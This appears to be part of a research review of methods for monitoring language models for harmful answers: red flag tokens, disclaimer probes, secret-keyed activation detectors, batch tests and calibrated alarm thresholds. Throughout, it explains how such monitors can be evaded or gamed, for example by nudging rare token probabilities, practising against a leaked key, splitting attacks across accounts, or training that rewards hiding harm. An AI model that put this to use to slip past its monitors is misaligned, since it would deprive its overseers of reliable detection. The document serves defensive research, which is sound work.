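Models clearly have coarse control over their output probabilities. A model that follows an instruction to answer in a particular data format gives most of its first-token probability to the symbol that format begins with. Precise control is harder. In 2024, Laine and colleagues tested it by asking models to produce words with specified probabilities, as part of their Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tasks about what language models know about themselves. Models have changed so much since then that the results are mainly of historical interest.

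A reasoning model could pass such a test without ever producing the requested distribution just before its answer, because it may already have chosen the answer in its reasoning. If the target for a word is 70 per cent, the model could choose that word while reasoning in seven runs out of ten.

More recent evidence concerns a related skill, the control of written reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark for this skill. Nobody knew about the ability when the model came out, because the benchmark did not exist yet. This result does not show that the model could also control its probabilities. Language models are used to following instructions about what to write, but few ordinary instructions mention token probabilities.

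Output probabilities are also harder to falsify than written reasoning, because the model's words are sampled from them. A model can write that it will not take a shortcut and then take one. But if it gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 as the first token, and the sampler uses the same probabilities the monitor reads, the response will begin with "Sorry" 98 per cent of the time. It can still continue with a harmful answer.

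Lowering a token's log-odds changes many responses only if the token is probable. Lowering the probability of "Sorry" from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces its log-odds by 4.4 and changes the first word of about 80 per cent of responses. Lowering the probability of "Cannot" from one in ten thousand to one in a million reduces its log-odds by 4.6 but changes only about one response in ten thousand. MULI gets much of its accuracy from improbable tokens like this. A model or a trainer could therefore change MULI's score a lot with almost no visible change in behaviour, if they could control such small probabilities precisely enough.

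## Ways to make these monitors harder to game

A refusal-based alarm is often weakest on the prompts that matter most, because a successful jailbreak also makes a refusal less likely. Some developers have tried to fix this by training the model to produce a separate warning signal that should rise as a harmful answer unfolds. Other remedies change how the operator uses a signal, for example by keeping part of the monitor secret or judging many prompts together.

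### Tokens that exist only to warn

The idea began as a way to adjust how often a model refuses. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) added two new tokens to a model's vocabulary, one meaning "refuse" and one meaning "respond". They put the matching token in front of every training response, so the model learned to start each response with one of the two. An operator can then set a probability threshold for the "refuse" token without retraining the model. If the token has a probability of 0.3, the model refuses at a threshold of 0.2 and answers at a threshold of 0.5.

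Jain and colleagues were not defending against attackers, and they warn that a refusal does not always follow the token. The token also appears only at the start of a response, so it can't signal harm that begins later.

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, moved the signal into the body of the response. They took harmful answers, picked a random point in each, and trained the model to make a "red flag" token more probable at the positions leading up to that point. Training minimises

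L = a × KL(harmless answers) + b × KL(text after the token) − c × Σ ln p(red flag)

where a, b and c are weights. The two KL terms penalise the model for drifting from its original distribution, on harmless answers and on whatever follows the token. The last term rewards it for making the token likely in harmful answers. Ordinary safety training has to replace a harmful answer with a refusal, whereas this training mostly leaves the answer alone and marks it.

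The monitor raises an alarm when the token's probability passes 0.001 on two of the tested models and 0.01 on the third, even if the model has not written the token. The service removes the token from any text it sends to the user.

On 159 harmful requests, refusals and red flags together stopped nearly every attack in which the attacker wrote the first words of the answer or repeated the request up to sixteen times. The red flag token's probability also rose when a harmful request came after a long harmless conversation, although the training examples contained only single exchanges. The model's scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. But the test included only 159 harmless prompts, too few to establish a false positive rate as low as 0.1 per cent.

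### Two obstacles and a learned link

An ordinary jailbreak only has to stop the model from refusing. Against a model with a red flag token, it also has to keep the token's probability low throughout the harmful answer:

P(undetected harm) = P(harm) × P(no flag, given harm)

If a jailbreak gets a harmful answer in 60 per cent of attempts and the monitor misses 5 per cent of harmful answers, 3 per cent of attempts succeed undetected. A refusal monitor tends to miss a large share of harmful answers. Red flag training aims to reduce that share by making the red flag token more probable as the model writes harmful text.

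The model still learned the link between the token and harm from examples, and Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that this link depends on their training data. Softmax gives the token a probability as it does any other token. On two of their three models, an attack with access to the model's internals bypassed both the refusals and the token. A trainer could also break the link without visibly changing the model's text, by making the token much less probable. The same is true of the rare tokens that MULI reads.

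Customers who fine-tune a model can damage the link too. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore stored the red flag training as a separate set of weight changes, which a host can reapply after a customer's fine-tuning. They tested this on a model they had fine-tuned on about 100 harmful examples. The restored token again distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, though catching more harmful answers still meant more false alarms. A version trained to put the token only at the start of the response did much worse, which is further evidence against relying on the first position.

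### Testing a warning as the answer grows

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, noticed that a jailbroken model sometimes adds a disclaimer after a harmful answer. Their monitor tests whether a disclaimer would fit before the model gets that far. At random points in the answer, it appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the text and measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical". This resembles Aranguri's method of inserting a sentence about being tested. The score is

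s = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(dᵢ | prompt, answer so far, "Note that this is", earlier d)

where d₁ to dₙ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". A low score means that the warning fits. The alarm threshold is 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 0.14, for each token.

In one published example, a model wrote a guide to a crime. The score was 4.37 after the introduction, between 0.07 and 0.23 at points within the harmful steps, and 5.29 after a reassuring final paragraph. A monitor that checked only the finished answer would have missed it. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show the same problem on a larger scale:

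| Points checked | Safe outcomes, AutoDAN-Turbo | Safe outcomes, ReNeLLM | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 26.7% | 20.4% | 1.00 |
| End of answer only | 28.8% | 33.1% | – |
| 5% of tokens | 93.1% | 81.5% | 1.12 |
| 20% of tokens | 96.0% | 87.9% | 1.48 |

Across seven published programs that write jailbreaks, including AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM, the monitor raised the average share of safe outcomes from 31.0 to 95.1 per cent on Qwen and from 12.3 to 98.2 per cent on Mistral. It did less well on some other models. On GLM-4-9b, only 61 per cent of outcomes were safe against one attack. The monitor also stopped 18 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest on Qwen and 11 on Mistral.

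Zhao and colleagues computed the score with a copy of the model, tuned on about a thousand examples to widen the gap between harmful and harmless text. The original model still writes the answers, which preserves their quality, and tampering with it doesn't automatically change the score. On three of the attacks, the method produced safe outcomes 93.1 per cent of the time with the tuning and 90.3 per cent without it.

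The score depends heavily on the choice of phrase. On answers to one kind of jailbreak, "illegal and unethical" averaged 0.58 on the untuned Qwen, while "not allowed and harmful" averaged 4.39. A harmful answer that the model does not associate with illegality could therefore pass. None of the seven attacks targeted the score, so the high success rates apply to attackers who didn't know about the monitor.

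### Keeping a key secret

Chen and colleagues suggested hiding their detector from attackers, but a whole detection method is hard to keep secret for long. Cryptographers usually publish the method and hide a short key that an operator can replace. *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to a monitor that reads activations.

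They describe the contest as a game in which the provider picks a random key and trains a model and a detector that depend on it. The attacker knows the method, can send any number of prompts and sees the model's answers, but can't see the key or the activations. The attacker wins by getting at least one harmful answer without setting off the detector on any query.

The key is a random direction w among the model's activations. Fine-tuning pushes the activations of harmful answers towards w and those of harmless answers away from it, while a KL penalty holds the output distribution near the original. At each token t, the detector then measures the alignment

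cₜ = (hₜ · w) / (|hₜ| |w|)

where hₜ is the activation. The detector averages this over the answer and raises an alarm above a threshold.

An attacker can build a practice copy of the detector with a different key and search for prompts that evade it. This gives limited information about the real detector, because two random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 numbers per activation, their alignment is typically about 0.016 (1/√4096), where 1 means they point the same way. A prompt that avoids the practice direction may still produce activations along the real one.

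The paper's abstract reports that the keyed monitor beats guard models (separate classifiers such as Llama Guard) by up to 52 per cent. This appears to be a difference in AUROC, since the keyed monitor scored 0.96 and Llama Guard 0.44 on harmful requests translated into other languages. But another guard model, QwenGuard, scored 0.92 on the same requests, and a later version of the paper labels these attacks non-adaptive. A more relevant result in that version is that attacks prepared without the right key evaded the keyed monitor 37 per cent of the time and the monitors without keys at least 79 per cent of the time.

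If the key leaks, the attacker can practise on the real detector and keep only the prompts that pass, so every prompt they keep evades it. The provider would then have to fine-tune the model again with a new key. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters took about four hours on one graphics processor. Information about the key could also leak gradually if the service blocks an account after every alarm, because an attacker with many accounts would learn which prompts the detector catches.

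The fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 84.2 to 77.1 per cent, though most other benchmarks changed by about two percentage points or less. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the monitor caught between 21 and 74 per cent of harmful answers, depending on the attack. It did better at a narrower task. When Aremu and colleagues planted secrets about 20 fictional people in a model and gave each person a separate key, the monitor caught about 80 per cent of attempts to extract a secret at a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent. Detecting a particular secret is probably easier than detecting harm in general.

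These results apply to output probabilities only by analogy. An operator could keep a warning phrase secret, but a randomly chosen phrase would probably work badly without extra training, because scores vary so much between phrases. The red flag token is easier to hide, because its wording doesn't matter. But the operator must also hide its probability from users, who could otherwise use it to practise evading the monitor.

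### Looking at prompts together

A user who tries fifty wordings of a harmful request may find one that looks harmless by itself, even though the fifty together look much more suspicious. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a 2026 paper, considers a harder case, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and sends each from a different account. A monitor that scores one conversation at a time has little chance of detecting the whole task.

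A two-sample test estimates whether two collections came from the same distribution. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) applies such a test to the activations a batch of prompts produces. The operator supplies a reference collection known to contain no attacks. The test gives the batch an anomaly score and identifies the features that differ, which should help an analyst find the prompts responsible. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

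Harmless traffic dilutes the signal. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a mixed batch as

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × Q

where P is the distribution of harmless queries, Q is that of attack queries, and ρ is the attackers' share. Suppose attack prompts score two standard deviations above harmless ones on average. They raise the average of the whole batch by only 2ρ standard deviations, while the random error in that average shrinks with the square root of the batch size. If the alarm requires a shift of three standard errors, the batch must contain about (3 / 2ρ)² prompts:

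| Attack share ρ | Prompts in the batch | Attack prompts among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 225 | 23 |
| 1% | 22,500 | 225 |
| 0.1% | 2,250,000 | 2,250 |

An attacker who hides among ten times as much harmless traffic can send ten times as many prompts before reaching the alarm level. The operator can counter this by grouping related accounts, but has to guess which accounts are related.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) measures how well grouping works against people who copy a model by collecting its answers. Its monitor caught campaigns spread over many accounts in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with about 2 per cent false alarms, while monitors of single accounts caught almost none. The paper also proves that a campaign is undetectable if its queries follow the same distribution as harmless traffic, for much the same reason that a perfectly hidden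 message is. The monitor detects coordination, which can be innocent, so a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks like someone copying it.

The same approach could work with refusal-token probabilities instead of activations. A harmful request always differs from harmless traffic in content, but it could still match on the few features that a test measures.

### Alarms with a known error rate

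Monitors that read many positions have many chances to raise a false alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, avoid this problem by setting the threshold on whole answers. They take n harmless answers, known as the calibration set, and count the number k that would raise an alarm at any point. To keep the false positive rate at or below ε, they choose the most sensitive threshold for which

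(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 999 harmless answers and a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the threshold must flag no more than nine of them. A new harmless answer from the same source is equally likely to take any place when all 1,000 are ranked by suspicion. It raises an alarm only if it is among the ten most suspicious, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening.

For a target of 0.1 per cent, the threshold must not flag any of the 999 harmless answers, and with fewer answers no threshold satisfies the formula. The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a higher false-alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues offer a stricter guarantee that holds for, say, 95 per cent of possible sets. For the same target, it needs about 3,000 harmless answers with no false alarms.

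Both versions assume that future harmless answers resemble the calibration set, so a data shift could raise the real false-alarm rate until the operator calibrates again. Attackers do not directly affect this bound, because it concerns only harmless answers. A corresponding bound on missed harm assumes that future harmful answers resemble the labelled examples, but an adaptive attacker looks for answers that don't.

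A calibrated threshold also can't improve a weak signal. Schirmer and colleagues monitored Mistral-7B's solutions to mathematics problems at a target false positive rate of about 30 per cent. The monitor caught over 90 per cent of wrong solutions when a separate model checked each step, but only around 50 per cent when it used Mistral's own token log probabilities. This shows that output probabilities, which don't require a second model, can be a poor substitute for a separate checker. The result doesn't settle how well they detect harm, because mathematical errors differ from harmful answers.

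### When two monitors miss the same thing

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful prompts, and an operator raises the alarm when either one fires. Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, one monitor misses 100. If the misses are independent, the other catches 90 of those, and 10 prompts get past both, or 1 per cent. If one method of attack defeats both monitors, all 100 get past, and the second monitor has added nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

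m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the miss rate and r is the correlation between the misses. With m = 0.1, even a modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7 per cent, nearly four times the figure for independent monitors.

Using two monitors can also increase false alarms. If each flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts, together they can flag up to 2 per cent. To stay at 1 per cent, an operator has to make both less sensitive, which is why Karne's seven monitors together missed more than the best one alone. Requiring both monitors to fire would reduce false alarms, but it would raise the share of missed harm from 10 to 19 per cent if the misses were independent.

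Refusal-token probability, MULI and the compliance–refusal margin all depend on the same model's logits, so a prompt that lowers one may well lower the others. A separate classifier or a batch test is a better complement to any of them. But a low correlation between two monitors on existing jailbreaks is only weak evidence that they are independent, because an informed attacker would look for prompts that defeat both. Replaying the sampler's random draws adds protection against a different threat, a dishonest host.

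Giving each detector its own secret key may help keep their misses independent. If each detector misses 37 per cent of attacks, four independent ones should all miss the same attack 0.37⁴, or 1.9 per cent, of the time. Aremu and colleagues measured 1.6 per cent. Their earlier version found that some harmful answers produce a weak signal under every key, which would make the misses overlap, but the overlap was evidently small in the test with four keys. The result depends on all four keys remaining secret.

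### Whether to train on the monitor

The main argument against rewarding a model for good monitor readings is that training may then improve the readings without reducing the harm, as happened with Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning. A monitor kept out of training can still reveal such gaming, and it gives an inspector a measurement that the developer has not already optimised.

On the other hand, a developer who never trains on a good signal gives up a chance to make the model safer, and several of the remedies described here work only because developers trained the model with the monitor in mind. The effect of such training depends on what it rewards. Red flag training uses labelled examples and rewards a high reading on harmful text, which makes the monitor more accurate. Training that rewards a safe reading on everything the model writes also rewards hiding harm. Training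 on labelled examples can still go wrong if the labels are poor, because the model learns to reproduce their mistakes.

It is also hard to keep a monitor out of training completely. Safety training raises the probability of refusal openings, so it always affects what a refusal monitor measures. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best reading is also optimising for that reading, even without using it as a reward. Keeping one monitor separate may not be enough, because *Neural Chameleons* shows that a model that learns to evade some activation monitors can also evade others that were not used in its training.

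A reasonable compromise is to train with one monitor and reserve a different kind for the final check. The developer would record how often anyone consulted the reserved monitor and replace it after repeated use. This makes gaming easier to notice, though there is little evidence on how well it works.

### What an adaptive evaluation should report

Claims of robustness are hard to compare because evaluations count success differently. Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts:

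| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 25 | 15 |
| Refusal or harmless answer | 60 | 100 |

The attacker avoided the alarm in 115 attempts (57.5 per cent). Of the 40 harmful answers, 15 (37.5 per cent) escaped detection. Only those 15 attempts, 7.5 per cent of the total, achieved what the attacker wanted. An evaluation should report all four counts so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. Aremu and colleagues use the rate among harmful answers, which measures the detector well but doesn't show how often an attack works.

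The evaluation should show how success grows with the number of attempts, and whether an alarm ends the attack. It should also state what the attacker could see and change: the prompt, the weights or the sampler, the monitor's scores, and any secret key. A failed attack is good evidence of the monitor's robustness only if the attack was competent. Evaluators can check this by running the attack with the secret key or with the monitor switched off, where it should succeed. They should also vary how much the attack prioritises evasion over harmful content.

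False positive rates should be measured on fresh data, including both ordinary traffic and harmless prompts that look suspicious. *TERM* (2026), which compares six monitoring signals on 3,600 answers, sets its thresholds to allow at most 5 per cent false alarms on training data and notes that the rate on test data may differ. It also counts every prompt from a jailbreak collection as a positive case, whether or not the answer was unsafe. That is a fair way to test whether a monitor recognises jailbreaks, but testing whether it detects harm requires judging each answer, with people checking a sample of the automatic labels.

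Finally, the evaluation should give results separately for each model and attack, with the number of cases behind every percentage. An average could hide failures like the one Bosco and Srinivasan's probe had on RWKV-6.
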